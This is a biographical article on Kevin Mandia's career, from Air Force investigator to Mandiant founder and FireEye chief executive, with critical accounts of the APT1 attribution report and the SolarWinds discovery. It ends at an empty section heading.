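# The career of Kevin Mandia, from the US Air Force to Mandiant, FireEye and Google Cloud

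## How did Kevin Mandia become an investigator of computer break-ins?

Kevin Mandia is an American computer security executive and former Air Force investigator. In 2004 he founded Mandiant, a firm that companies and governments call in after someone has broken into their computers. He now runs Armadin, a startup that uses AI to attack corporate networks to test their defences. In September 2026, *Amazon’s new board member is a cybersecurity founder* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had named him to its board.

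The work that made his name is called incident response: finding out how intruders entered a computer network and what they took, then removing them. It leans heavily on computer forensics, which means recovering and interpreting evidence from computers, often to a standard that a court would accept. Much of both comes down to reading log files, the running records that computers keep of their own activity. Here is an invented log from a server at an aircraft maker, much simplified:

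| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:11:04 | Login failed, user Jones, from an address outside the company |
| 02:11:09 | Login failed, user Jones, same address |
| 02:13:52 | Login accepted, user Jones, same address |
| 02:16:30 | User Jones copies the file "wing design" to the same address |
| 02:19:47 | User Jones creates a new account, "backup2" |

If Jones was asleep at two in the morning, someone else had the password. The fourth line shows what was lost. The fifth matters most for the clean-up, because a company that changes only Jones's password leaves the intruder a second way in. A responder would therefore delete "backup2", then search every other machine's logs for the same outside address. A forensic examiner would copy the disk before anyone altered it, record who handled the copy, and check whether the intruder had edited the log, but none of this would establish who was at the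 keyboard.

Some evidence, such as the list of running programs and open connections, is never logged. It is held in memory and disappears when someone switches the machine off, so a responder tries to collect it first. The outline that Black Hat (2008) published for a two-day class Mandia taught at a security conference covered this kind of evidence, rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), and logs from Windows and Unix, the family of operating systems that ran most servers in the 1990s.

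### From Lafayette College to the Pentagon

Mandia studied computer science at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania from 1988 to 1992. An Air Force scholarship paid for his studies through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students as officers in return for military service. In The Decibel Podcast's *Kevin Mandia, Founder and CEO of Mandiant*, the fullest account he has given of his early life, he says he combined an interest in law enforcement with computers and came to security from the defensive side. He has never claimed to have spent his youth hacking.

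Mandia chose computer security almost by accident. New lieutenants at the Pentagon were queuing to see a colonel who would hand out their assignments, and Mandia went in first because nobody else wanted to. The colonel offered six kinds of job. Five had plenty of openings, but computer security had only one, and Mandia says he took it because it was scarce. In *The CEO who caught the Chinese spies red-handed*, a *Fortune* profile (Easton, 2013), he called computer security "the least bad option". The two accounts are compatible, and neither suggests that he felt a calling to the field.

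Mandia joined the 7th Communications Group at the Pentagon, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2017 biography, *Kevin Mandia*. He worked on the security of mainframes, large central computers that many people share. He reset pass phrases and checked who had opened what on top secret, secret and unclassified systems. He has said he did not want to stay "the nerd looking at log files". But a person who spends months on records of ordinary use learns what it looks like, which is most of what it takes to notice the 02:13 login above.

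Mandia has given both 1992 and 1993 as the year he started in the Air Force. On the FBI's podcast *Ahead of the Threat* in November 2024, he first said 1993, then corrected himself and said he served from May 1992 to March 1998. Potomac Officers Club's *Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye*, a profile that draws on his LinkedIn page, also says he joined in 1992. Easton puts his arrival at the Pentagon in 1993. The corrected dates are the best available for his service as a whole. If he was commissioned at graduation in May 1992 and began full-time duty at the Pentagon some months later, that would explain why 1993 also appears, and it would fit the "five-and-a-half years" of service he mentioned on the same podcast. This is a guess, though, and his own story of the colonel's queue, which he places in May 1992, counts against it.

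### Forensic science at night, then the investigators

While at the Pentagon, Mandia enrolled in a master's degree in forensic science at George Washington University. He had wanted that kind of work since he was a teenager watching *Quincy, M.E.*, a television drama about a medical examiner who solves murders. Cyber Magazine (2023) dates the start of the degree to 1993, and The Official Board's *Kevin Mandia*, an entry in a directory of executives, gives 1995 for the degree. The degree was in traditional forensics, and a friend told Easton that fellow lieutenants thought Mandia crazy for "studying cadavers at night" when computing was growing so fast.

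Mandia transferred to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (AFOSI), which handles the service's criminal and counterintelligence investigations, because he hoped to attend crime scenes. On his first day, he told the FBI podcast, somebody noticed that he had degrees in both computing and forensics and suggested computer crime instead. He says he had wanted to work in neither computer crime nor cybersecurity and ended up in both by chance.

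Potomac Officers Club and The Decibel Podcast both say that Mandia became a special agent in 1996 and left in 1998, so he was an agent for about two years. His public descriptions tend to make this period sound longer. In *Cyber Threats and Ongoing Efforts to Protect the Nation*, Mandia (2011) told a House committee that he had founded Mandiant after "several years" as an AFOSI agent, leaving out the six years he spent at other companies in between. On the FBI podcast, he said he had spent his service "primarily" in AFOSI, but if the 1996 date is right, he spent more of it as a computer security officer.

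According to Easton, Mandia's cases ranged from a child pornography investigation on a military base to Chinese and Russian hacking. In most of the intrusions Mandia remembers, someone used a publicly available exploit, code that takes advantage of a known flaw, against a Unix server. The motive was usually espionage. The United States did not export its supercomputers, which researchers used to simulate weapons, so a foreign service that wanted to see those simulations had to break into the Unix machines connected to them.

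One such case showed him what was at stake, he said in American Optimist's *AI Hackers Are Here; Cybersecurity Legend Kevin Mandia Is Building the Answer* (2026). Russian intruders were "exporting display", using a Unix feature that runs a program on one computer and shows its window on another, which lets scientists work remotely. The intruders used it to run American weapons simulation software on American hardware and watch the results from Russia, without having to steal the program or own a computer that could run it.

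Few people investigated computer break-ins in the mid-1990s. Few senior officers cared much about the work, since they hardly used email, but base commanders did care when their own base had just suffered an intrusion. Mandia recalls making slides at four or five in the morning for briefings where he had to explain what had happened. He had little training and often worked it out from the manual.

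Mandia is less consistent about which foreign threat he encountered first. On The Decibel Podcast, he said the first serious threat he saw came from China, in 1995. On American Optimist, he said the first was the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, with China soon after, and he dated his first response to Chinese government hacking to 1996. He also told that programme he was responding to intrusions as an AFOSI agent by 1995, a year before the date he gives elsewhere. These are small slips about events thirty years old, but they suggest treating any single year he recalls as approximate.

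Mandia left the Air Force in March 1998. He told Easton that he had grown impatient with its hierarchy and processes, and that anyone who wants to move fast will find government "a tough place to be". The market outside government was also growing. He recalls that criminals appeared in large numbers that year because businesses were putting Windows servers online to take credit card payments and had little idea how to protect them.

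### The FBI briefing of 1998

Mandia says two moments of about fifteen seconds each decided his career. The first was stepping forward in the colonel's queue. The second came in the summer of 1998, when he was 27 and training FBI agents as a contractor. He received an invitation, with little explanation, to a Wednesday afternoon briefing at FBI headquarters.

At the front of the room, another contractor was going through records from an Air Force system that monitored network traffic. Such records list each packet of data sent between computers, with its time, sender and recipient, and an analyst has to work out from thousands of these lines what a person was doing. Mandia thought the speaker was getting it wrong. He says he has a rule of never interrupting, but he broke it and explained what the attacker was actually doing. The speaker sat down, and Mandia walked to the front and finished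 going through the log.

He believes the intrusions were part of what investigators came to call Moonlight Maze. That campaign ran from 1996 to 1998 and reached the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Energy, military contractors and university researchers. The intruders took tens of thousands of files, including technical research, military maps and details of how American forces were organised. BeyondTrust, a security company, describes it as one of the first major cyber espionage operations against US government systems.

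The only evidence for the briefing is Mandia's own account, which he gave many years later. He did not name the speaker, and he hedged on the name of the case. The setting is plausible, because he had left the Air Force that March and several biographies say he taught the FBI straight afterwards. His role in the case is less clear. He says the moment gave him "a position to help", and by the end of 1999 the Moonlight Maze task force had forty specialists from law enforcement, the military and other parts of government. He could probably read those logs better than the speaker, but this evidence does not show that he led the investigation.

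### Teaching the FBI, and writing the book

From 1998 to 2000, Mandia worked at Sytex, a contractor that Lockheed Martin later bought. Sources differ on his title. A Lafayette College event biography gives it as Director of Information Security, the Potomac Officers Club as "director of training", and the Senate Intelligence Committee biography as "a director" in the security consulting division. The last is the safest because it is the least specific, though much of his work in those years was training.

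At the FBI's request, Mandia built a course on responding to intrusions. According to an author's note reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's, by the time he was at Foundstone, his next employer, he had taught it to more than 400 FBI agents, as well as to staff of the CIA, NASA, the State Department and the Postal Service. Later biographies repeat the figure, but they all seem to derive from the same text, so they don't independently confirm it.

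The agents learned to break into a network before they learned to investigate a break-in, on the theory that people who know how to rob a bank are better at catching robbers. Antivirus software of the time worked largely by comparing files with a list of known malicious patterns. Compressing and encrypting a malicious program changed its pattern but not what it did when it ran. Mandia says that in one classroom exercise, which stayed with him, he could teach agents with no experience of writing such programs to get past antivirus in under three minutes. If that was so, a company that relied on antivirus would be broken into sooner or later and would need to call someone for help.

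He put the method into a textbook with Chris Prosise, a friend from the Air Force. *Incident response* (Prosise and Mandia, 2001) explained how to investigate computer crime in a little over 500 pages. According to Help Net Security's review of the book, *Incident Response*, there was hardly anything else to read on the subject at the time. Chuvakin, reviewing it for a trade magazine, singled out the chapters on preserving evidence and on the legal limits of monitoring, where an administrator who watches users in breach of company policy can break the law. The book also explained network data formats and file systems from the basics, so that police officers could use it.

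Later sources confuse the titles. The 2001 book is *Incident Response: Investigating Computer Crime*. Library records list the second edition as Prosise and Mandia (2003), *Incident response and computer forensics*. Easton gives the later title to the earlier book, while the Senate committee and Black Hat both give the 2003 edition a subtitle, *Performing Computer Forensics*, that is not in the library record. They also count two books, though one book in two editions would be more accurate. The publisher's blurb, which appears in O'Reilly's *Incident Response & Computer Forensics, 2nd Ed*, credits the new edition to "FBI insiders". Mandia had taught the FBI as a contractor, but he had served as an agent in AFOSI.

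The second edition added chapters on forensic analysis and repairing the damage, with real cases, including one called "Welcome to Invita". Invita was a sham company that the FBI set up to lure two Russian hackers, Alexei Ivanov and Vasily Gorshkov, to the United States in 2000. Mandia worked on their case. He remembers that the pair's computers had no word processor or email, just scripts for buying and selling goods with stolen credit cards.

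### What Foundstone taught him

In May 2000 Prosise rang and urged Mandia to join Foundstone, a security startup that George Kurtz and Stuart McClure had founded. Mandia had seen what real attackers did, and he doubted that a group of former consultants had. He stopped at a bookshop and bought *Hacking Exposed*, the manual that Kurtz and McClure had written with Joel Scambray. After reading it, he thought the three were inferring what attackers did without having responded to breaches, but were very good at it. He chose Foundstone over what he recalls as an offer from Microsoft.

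He was its director of computer forensics until 2003. According to Black Hat's biography for his 2008 class, he built the forensics group from nothing into a multi-million-dollar practice, went in person to dozens of incidents a year, and testified as an expert on stolen intellectual property and international intrusions. An instructor's biography is promotional, but the outline is consistent with an earlier alumni profile by Lafayette College.

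Programs communicate over a network through numbered channels called ports. An intruder who wants to come back will often leave a hidden program listening on one, so a responder needs to know which ports are open on a machine and which program opened each. Responders could find this out on Linux, but Mandia says there was no way to do so on Windows. He remembers complaining about it and a colleague named Joel, evidently Scambray, offering to write a tool. That tool, Fport, listed the open ports and the program that had opened each one.

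It was a small program, but Mandia took a general idea from it, which he describes as "automating what the experts knew". A responder on a case runs into a question that no tool can answer, a specialist works out how to answer it, and a programmer turns the method into software that someone less skilled can run on the next case. Finding good questions depends on investigating breaches. A company that only sold software would have to guess what the questions were, and Mandia thought *Hacking Exposed* had relied on similar guesswork.

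Foundstone was a poor place to build a business on that idea because its founders were on the West Coast and cared mostly about vulnerability management, which means finding weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Mandia was in Washington doing incident response, and he felt sidelined as the company grew. He has said that responding to breaches was the only thing he was good at and that he had no other idea for a company. In February 2004 he started his own incident response company.

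## How did Mandiant grow, and what did its report on Chinese hacking do?

Mandia founded his company as Red Cliff Consulting on 26 February 2004 and renamed it Mandiant in February 2006. He wrote the business plan in a Starbucks, and by his account on The Decibel Podcast it was little more than a list of about 55 companies he wanted as customers. He says all but two eventually signed.

Mandia assumed that someone would eventually break into any large company, however well it defended itself. Most intruders got in by fooling an employee, and the best would find flaws that programmers had missed. The firm warned customers on its early website that they could not "solely rely on preventive measures", and later told them that breaches were inevitable. Mandia admits that neither message helped sales much.

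If prevention fails, a company can still limit how long the intruder stays. An aircraft maker that notices a strange 2 a.m. login the next morning may have lost one file, but if it takes a year to notice, it may have lost every design it owns. Easton reported that in 2011 companies typically called Mandiant about a year after the break-in, often because the FBI had phoned them first.

### Consulting first, software later

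Clients don't order breach responses in advance, so the firm also sold security assessments and penetration tests, in which consultants try to break into a client's network with its permission. Responders charged about $400 an hour and worked most weekends. Mandia compares the job to that of an emergency room doctor who is always on call, and he says Mandiant has more former employees than current ones.

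Mandia had meant the consulting to be temporary. "Mandiant was supposed to be an endpoint company", he told The Decibel Podcast, meaning one that sold software to protect individual laptops and servers. Consulting would pay for the software and, as at Foundstone, show the programmers what to build. About two years in, he hired Dave Merkel to run engineering. After each case, responders recorded the traces the intruders had left, such as network addresses, in a database so that they could search the next client's machines for them.

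The plan partly worked. By 2013 Mandiant sold a tool for investigating individual machines, gave away a simpler one called Redline, and had just released a product that watched a network, raised an alarm and froze the attacker. But the firm was still best known for its consultants. Mandia concedes that George Kurtz of Foundstone, who later co-founded CrowdStrike, built the endpoint company Mandia had wanted to build.

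Mandiant had about 35 employees after nearly three years. Easton counted 319 in July 2013, and the company had roughly 500 when FireEye bought it that December. Mandia remembers about 400 in February 2013, which doesn't fit Easton's count, so the headcounts are approximate. Revenue passed $100 million in 2012, and Easton put average growth at 65% a year. At that rate, revenue in 2004 would have been a little under $2 million, about what three busy consultants would bill at $400 an hour, so the figures are consistent.

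Most of this growth came from customers targeted by Chinese hackers. "If you take away Chinese cyberespionage, I don't think Mandiant survives", Mandia said on the podcast. He dates the Chinese intruders' move from military networks into private companies to about 2003. This work gave Mandiant unusually good knowledge of Chinese hacking, but the company also had a commercial interest in persuading other companies that the threat was real.

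### Was it self-funded?

In 2011 Mandiant raised $70 million from Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and One Equity Partners, then part of J.P. Morgan Chase. Official biographies nevertheless call the company self-funded, and Mandia has said it was still self-funded in 2013. He says more than 80% of the $70 million went to existing shareholders, whom he describes as "a bunch of Air Force guys who had no furniture". If so, less than $14 million reached the company. He also says Mandiant made a profit in every year but one, so it probably could have survived without the money.

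However, Easton reported that the 2011 deal bought out early angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies), and one of Mandia's college friends was among the early backers. Mandiant was "self-funded" only in the sense that it grew for seven years without venture capital.

### The group Mandiant called APT1

In January 2010 Mandiant published its first report on what it called the advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning well-resourced intruders who break into a chosen organisation and keep coming back. Mandiant wrote then that the Chinese government might authorise such spying, but nobody could determine how far it was involved. Mandia recalls that one large company, in its own security report, told readers not to believe the hype.

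Three years later Mandiant dropped its earlier caution. Its 60-page report *APT1* (2013) attributed a single hacking group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army and gave defenders more than 3,000 technical indicators. The group, which Mandiant called APT1, was the most prolific of more than 20 that the firm had traced to China.

The group usually got in by email. In April 2012 it wrote to Mandiant's staff from a free webmail account in the name of Kevin Mandia, with a link to details of a supposed press release. Nobody clicked the link, which would have downloaded a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder send a computer commands from outside. APT1's backdoors connected out to the intruders' servers because firewalls are better at blocking connections coming in than going out. Once inside, the intruders collected passwords, moved to other machines, packed the files they wanted into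 compressed archives and copied them out.

Mandiant counted 141 victims in 20 industries since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. Some press accounts, including Easton's, give 147, and Mandiant's summary says "nearly 150", but Mandiant based its charts and calculations on 141. The intruders kept their access for an average of 356 days among the 91 victims for which Mandiant had an end date. The longest stay was 1,764 days, nearly five years.

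The largest theft Mandiant observed was 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. Its claim that APT1 stole "hundreds of terabytes" in total is an extrapolation. Even 200 terabytes would require an average of about 1.4 terabytes from every victim. Mandiant admitted that it often could not tell how much data was stolen, because the intruders deleted their archives and normal use of the machines overwrote the traces.

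### From the break-ins to Shanghai

The attribution has several steps, and some are much firmer than others.

Mandiant's analysts had to show that one group was behind all 141 break-ins. They compared traces, giving little weight to tools that anyone could download and more to programs they had seen nowhere else. APT1 used 42 families of backdoors that appeared to be its own, and two programs for stealing email that Mandiant had not seen any other group use. The group's existence was never much in doubt, because other researchers had come across the same intruders. *PLA Unit 61398*, an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of hacking groups, gives six other names for them, including Comment Crew.

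Mandiant next tried to find out where APT1 worked. The group usually connected to victims through "hop points", computers it had already broken into elsewhere, so a victim's logs would show an innocent third party. Mandiant monitored some of these computers in the United States. Over two years it recorded 1,905 sessions through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for operating a computer from a distance. The sessions came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, including 790 in Shanghai. Remote Desktop also transmits the user's keyboard setting, which in 97% of sessions was Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China.

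The intruders' use of a relay program called HTRAN also pointed to Shanghai. They often ran it on a hop point, and had to type in the address that should receive the victim's traffic. Mandiant saw them enter 614 different addresses, of which 613 belonged to the same four blocks of Shanghai addresses. This is better evidence than the logins alone, because an intruder who typed a false address would have lost the connection. The Shanghai machines could in principle have been relays too, but someone would have had to keep up that deception for years without a slip, in places where no victim was likely to look. Two of the four blocks listed contact details on Pudong Avenue, in Shanghai's Pudong New Area.

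### From Shanghai to Unit 61398

Mandiant then tried to identify individual hackers. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, and some of the hackers found it easiest to log in to them from the foreign machines they used for attacks, which exposed their personal accounts to anyone watching those machines. The report profiled three of the hackers by their online names.

UglyGorilla was the best-documented hacker. In January 2004 someone using that name asked a professor on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". That October he registered hugesoft.org, an internet domain that APT1 was still using in 2013. In 2007 he signed a piece of malicious software "No Doubt to Hack You, Writed by UglyGorilla". Other hackers leaked the user list of a security website in 2011, and Mandiant found his account on it. He had opened the account from one of the four Shanghai blocks, with the same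 email address he had given on the military site. On another site he gave his real name as Wang Dong.

The evidence about the unit itself came from public Chinese sources. An internal China Telecom memo that Mandiant found online identified Unit 61398 as the 2nd Bureau of the army's 3rd Department, which intercepts communications. The memo approved special fibre-optic connections for the unit on national defence grounds. Recruitment notices listed computing skills and English as requirements. The unit's central building, a twelve-storey block on Datong Road in Pudong, was finished in 2007, and Mandiant estimated from its floor space that it could hold about 2,000 people. Mandia says his staff had more or less watched it being built on Google Earth.

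Finally, Mandiant compared APT1 with Unit 61398. Both were large and in the same part of the city, and both needed English and had the same kind of target. Mandiant concluded that they were the same organisation. The only alternative it could see was that a secret group of mainland Chinese speakers was running a huge spying operation "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

### Where the evidence stopped

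The report contains no evidence that places a hacker inside the building. The addresses led to networks that served Pudong, a district of several million people, and only two of the four address blocks had a stated link to the district. David Sanger, who covered the report for the *New York Times*, told Easton that Mandiant's evidence took a reader only "to the front door". He still found the conclusion persuasive, because otherwise the attacks would have had to come from the noodle shops nearby.

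That joke leaves out more plausible explanations. Contractors could have done the work for the unit, or another Chinese agency could have operated from the same city. Mandiant noted that hackers can move between groups, and that other groups used tools written by SuperHard, one of the three hackers it named. These possibilities would change which office was responsible, but in most of them the Chinese state would still be behind the spying. The size of the operation also counts against private criminals, since it is hard to think who but the Chinese state would pay so many people to read the files of 20 industries. Mandiant also never saw APT1 steal money or destroy property.

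Some of the report's supporting detail was weak. One hacker often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant read as "2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section", a clever but unproven interpretation. The report also described Hebei, a province in northern China, as a borough of Shanghai, though this error doesn't affect its main findings.

Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the stolen files. Its most suggestive example was a wholesale company that APT1 broke into in 2008. Over the next two and a half years, the intruders repeatedly read the emails of the company's chief executive and chief lawyer. During that time, China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant acknowledged that this might be a coincidence.

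### The decision to publish

Mandiant did not normally disclose what it learned from clients. The case for an exception grew stronger after hackers broke into the *New York Times*, which in October 2012 had published an investigation into the wealth of Prime Minister Wen Jiabao's family. Mandiant's team watched the hackers for months before shutting them out. The hackers had routed their attacks through American universities and mostly started work at 8 a.m. Beijing time, according to Cyber Defense Magazine. The *Times* told its readers about the intrusion on 30 January 2013. Chinese officials demanded "solid proof", and Mandia admits that their demand partly baited him into publishing. He later said the newspaper had been "breached by these guys", meaning APT1, but Mandiant had attributed the intrusion to a different Chinese group, which it called APT12.

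Mandia was on an executive course at Harvard that February, and he hesitated to publish the report. "We'd have a gigantic bull's-eye on our back", he remembers thinking. One investor worried that hackers would steal and release embarrassing emails. Publishing the indicators would also lead APT1 to change its methods, making the group harder for Mandiant to follow. But about half of his employees were former military and wanted to publish. He showed the report to senior intelligence officials, who did not object, and warned only one of his five fellow board members. Mandia decided to publish when President Obama complained about foreign theft of corporate secrets in the State of the Union address on 12 February.

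The *Times* broke the story six days later, and *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the report on the company's site on 19 February. Mandia chose the Chinese New Year period for the release because many of the hackers would be on holiday, which gave companies time to block APT1's servers and backdoors before the hackers returned.

Mandia insists that he did not publish the report for marketing, and says he told Sanger that nobody would care. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Easton in 2013, that he had cooperated with the *Times* because its authority would add to his credibility and might help protect him. The report also appeared the week before RSA, one of the industry's largest conferences, and its indicators were ready to use in Mandiant's free software. He probably did want to expose the hackers, but he also made an effort to get the report noticed.

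### China's answer, and the indictment

China's foreign ministry called the report "irresponsible and unprofessional", and the state news agency Xinhua said it reeked of "a commercial stunt". The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* reported that Chinese officials called the findings "groundless". The charge of self-interest was reasonable, since the publicity was very good for Mandiant, but it does not explain away the login records. Virus Bulletin, a trade publication, had no stake in the firm. Its *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) noted the report's timing around the RSA conference and Mandiant's business with victims, but still judged the report far too detailed to dismiss as a PR exercise.

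American officials found the report useful because it used no classified information, so they could cite a private company's findings without revealing how their own agencies knew the same things. Alec Ross, who had recently left the State Department, told Easton that the report made it "easier to lean on China". Obama raised the thefts with President Xi Jinping in California that June, but Xi made no concessions.

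In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking American companies. One of them was Wang Dong, whom the prosecutors also identified as UglyGorilla. The charges are the best outside support for Mandiant's attribution, because prosecutors could draw on evidence that a private firm never sees. They are still only accusations, since nobody has arrested the five men and no court has tested the case. Hackett and Teregulova (2017), in *FireEye CEO*, credit the report with leading to the charges. The report surely made the charges easier to bring, but it is less clear how much it contributed to the prosecutors' case.

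### Did Chinese hacking fall afterwards?

On a podcast in August 2026, Mandia made a stronger claim for the report. He said that Mandiant had been seeing Chinese hackers break into as many as 70 companies a month, and that the number fell to zero for several months after publication. This account comes from Shortform's written summary of the episode, *#328 Kevin Mandia* (2026), which presents the drop as proof that public exposure deters governments.

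A drop is plausible, because APT1 had to abandon hundreds of domain names and rewrite much of its software, which takes time. But the figure of 70 a month must cover many Chinese groups. Mandiant had found 141 victims of APT1 in seven years, and the busy month it singled out, January 2011, had 17 new ones. The report had not exposed most of the other groups' tools, so they would probably all have stopped only if someone senior had ordered it.

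It is also possible that Mandiant lost sight of them. It looked for intruders partly by their known traces, and it had predicted in the report that APT1 would change those traces after reading it. Mandia told the podcast that he suspected his firm saw less than 2% of Chinese activity, so a zero in its own count is weak evidence about the rest. In July 2013, five months after publication, he told Easton that attacks on Mandiant's own systems had escalated.

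There is better evidence for a later decline in Chinese industrial spying. In September 2015, with the United States considering sanctions, China agreed to forbid hacking for commercial profit. Hackett and Teregulova reported that FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, saw a dramatic drop in such spying on American companies after the agreement. This was again the company's own count, but FireEye had little reason to exaggerate, because the drop had not helped its business. The drop also suggests that any pause in 2013 was short, since much spying was still going on two years later.

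## What happened to the company between the FireEye merger and the sale to Google?

Less than a year after publishing the APT1 report, Mandia sold Mandiant to FireEye, a Californian security firm that had gone public in September 2013. The deal closed on 30 December 2013, and FireEye announced it on 2 January 2014.

FireEye sold boxes that customers attached to their networks to inspect incoming email and web traffic. The box opened each suspicious file inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, and monitored what the file did. If a supposed invoice tried to install a backdoor, the box raised an alarm. Because it checked how files behaved, it could catch disguised programs like those Mandia's FBI students had slipped past antivirus software.

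After an alarm, a customer still has to find out whether the intruder has reached other machines and how to get the intruder out. Mandiant sold consulting and endpoint software for this work. FireEye (2014) counted more than two million endpoints running Mandiant's software. The two companies had been partners since April 2012.

Mandia told JP Mangalindan of *Fortune* that February that he had made the deal because Mandiant lacked a sales and marketing organisation and wanted to operate worldwide. He also called it "a way to IPO through their IPO", meaning that Mandiant's owners got tradable shares without having to list the company themselves. He preferred to call the deal a merger, though FireEye bought all of Mandiant and announced it as an acquisition.

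### What FireEye paid

FireEye agreed to issue 21.5 million shares and options and to pay about $106.5 million in cash. At $43.69 a share, the price on the day the deal closed, the shares and options were worth $939 million and the whole deal about $1.05 billion. By the day of the announcement, the share price had fallen to $41.13 and the deal was worth about $0.99 billion. That is why Primack (2014), in *Talking with Kevin Mandia*, put the price at nearly $1 billion, while NDTV later gave $1.05 billion. Both totals are a little high because they count options as full shares, and an option is worth less than a share because its holder must pay a set price to buy the share.

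About 90% of the payment was in FireEye stock, so the return for Mandiant's owners depended on FireEye's share price unless they sold quickly.

### From chief operating officer to chief executive

Mandia joined FireEye as chief operating officer. He became president in February 2015 and chief executive in June 2016, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee biography.

The company Mandia took over was growing more slowly each year. Fox Business' *How FireEye Inc. Burned to the Ground* put revenue growth at 163% in 2014, 46% in 2015 and 15% in 2016. Much of the 2014 growth came from the merger. Those rates and 2016 revenue of $714.1 million imply that FireEye had sales of about $162 million in 2013 and added roughly $264 million in 2014. Mandiant's revenue had passed $100 million in 2012.

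In May 2016, FireEye announced that Mandia would become CEO and reported poor results. It lost $155.9 million in the first quarter on revenue of $168 million, according to Fox Business' *FireEye names Mandia CEO, cuts full-year revenue forecast*. It also lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $815 million to between $780 million and $810 million. It had already cut about 200 jobs, and rivals such as Palo Alto Networks were competing for the same customers. Hardware sales had fallen by 16% in a year, while subscription revenue had risen by 58%.

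In August Mandia cut more jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that FireEye planned to lay off 300 to 400 of its 3,400 workers to save about $80 million a year, and that its finance chief blamed a slowdown in the services division, Mandiant's old business. The fall in Chinese industrial spying after the September 2015 agreement may have contributed. Mandia called the cuts "absolutely necessary", according to CRN's *FireEye Hammered By Changing Threat Landscape, Plans Channel Charge With New Products*, and the company aimed for an adjusted profit by the end of 2017.

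He also changed how FireEye sold its products. CRN's *FireEye Misses Revenue Estimates In Q4* described how the company was moving to sell almost everything through resellers, with fewer one-off price deals. FireEye offered its virtual machine technology as a cloud service and promoted Helix, a platform for managing security from one place.

The first results were mixed. In the last quarter of 2016 the net loss narrowed to $61.5 million from $136.1 million a year earlier, but Fortune (2017) reported that revenue had slipped very slightly, to $184.7 million. A company moving from hardware to subscriptions should expect some decline in revenue, because it books subscription revenue gradually over the contract. But billings, which also count subscription revenue still to come, fell by 14%, so customers were committing less money.

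FireEye was still losing money four years later, with a net loss of $207.3 million for 2020. That averages about $52 million a quarter, not much better than at the end of 2016. Its mix of business had changed more than its losses. FireEye (2021) reported that its platform, cloud subscriptions, managed services and consulting brought in 55% of its 2020 revenue, and that revenue from this part of the business was up 23% from the year before.

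### How FireEye found the SolarWinds hack

In late November 2020, a FireEye security alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This usually means the employee has bought a new phone. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered the phone, and realized that an intruder had access to the account.

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told two House committees that more than 100 employees then worked on the investigation almost around the clock. The intruders targeted specific people and documents, using a combination of techniques that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. On 8 December FireEye announced that it believed a foreign state had broken in.

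FireEye also disclosed that the intruders had stolen tools that its red team, or penetration testers, used on customers' networks. Because the tools could be used in real attacks, FireEye published more than 500 countermeasures. Mandia said none of the tools relied on a flaw that was still unknown to software makers. By late February, the company had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools.

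FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace was on a server running Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Mandia said analysts then took apart an Orion update containing 18,000 files and read through more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. They found a hidden backdoor there, in what Mandia called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion", and FireEye named it SUNBURST.

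FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published the technical details the next day. It also worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature in SUNBURST's code that stopped it from running, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

The intruders tampered with SolarWinds' build system, which turns programmers' source code into the program that customers install. The system added the backdoor at the last step, so a programmer rereading the source code would have found nothing wrong. The intruders tested the method with harmless code in October 2019, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent out the real backdoor in updates between March and June 2020.

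More than 17,000 organisations installed the update, by Mandia's count. The backdoor did nothing for its first 11 days, so that nobody would connect its first message to the attackers with the update. The delay was presumably also longer than the brief test a new file gets in a virtual machine. The program then looked for nearly 50 security products, including FireEye's, and switched them off.

The intruders did not use most of these openings. At the hundred or so organisations that interested them, they stole passwords and digital keys, then logged in as ordinary employees to read email and documents. They did this at FireEye for several months, sometimes spending a few hours in the network and returning a week later, as Mandia said in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

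FireEye, which sold protection against hackers, had missed hackers in its own network for months. Everyone else, including the US government, had missed them too. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, wondered whether the country would "still be in the dark" if FireEye had not found the backdoor and chosen to publish. Most of the detail about the discovery comes from FireEye, but the heads of SolarWinds and Microsoft testified beside Mandia and did not dispute it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company had first heard of the attack from FireEye.

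Senator Ron Wyden was less convinced that the attackers were almost unstoppable. The Internal Revenue Service had told him that it ran Orion on a server with no internet connection, an ordinary precaution that prevented the backdoor from contacting the intruders. Mandia's claim that the attack was "exceptionally hard to detect" is therefore a weaker excuse for the victims, since they did not need to detect the backdoor to make it useless. FireEye was also a victim, so it had an interest in the attackers appearing brilliant.

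Mandia was more careful about naming the attacker than he had been with APT1. The traces matched nothing in 17 years of FireEye's case records. He said the behaviour did not fit China, North Korea or Iran and was "most consistent" with Russia. Smith went further and named Russia's foreign intelligence service, which Mandia remembers facing as a young Air Force investigator. George Kurtz, by then head of CrowdStrike, said his firm could not corroborate the Russian link but had nothing to contradict it.

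### What Mandia asked Congress to do

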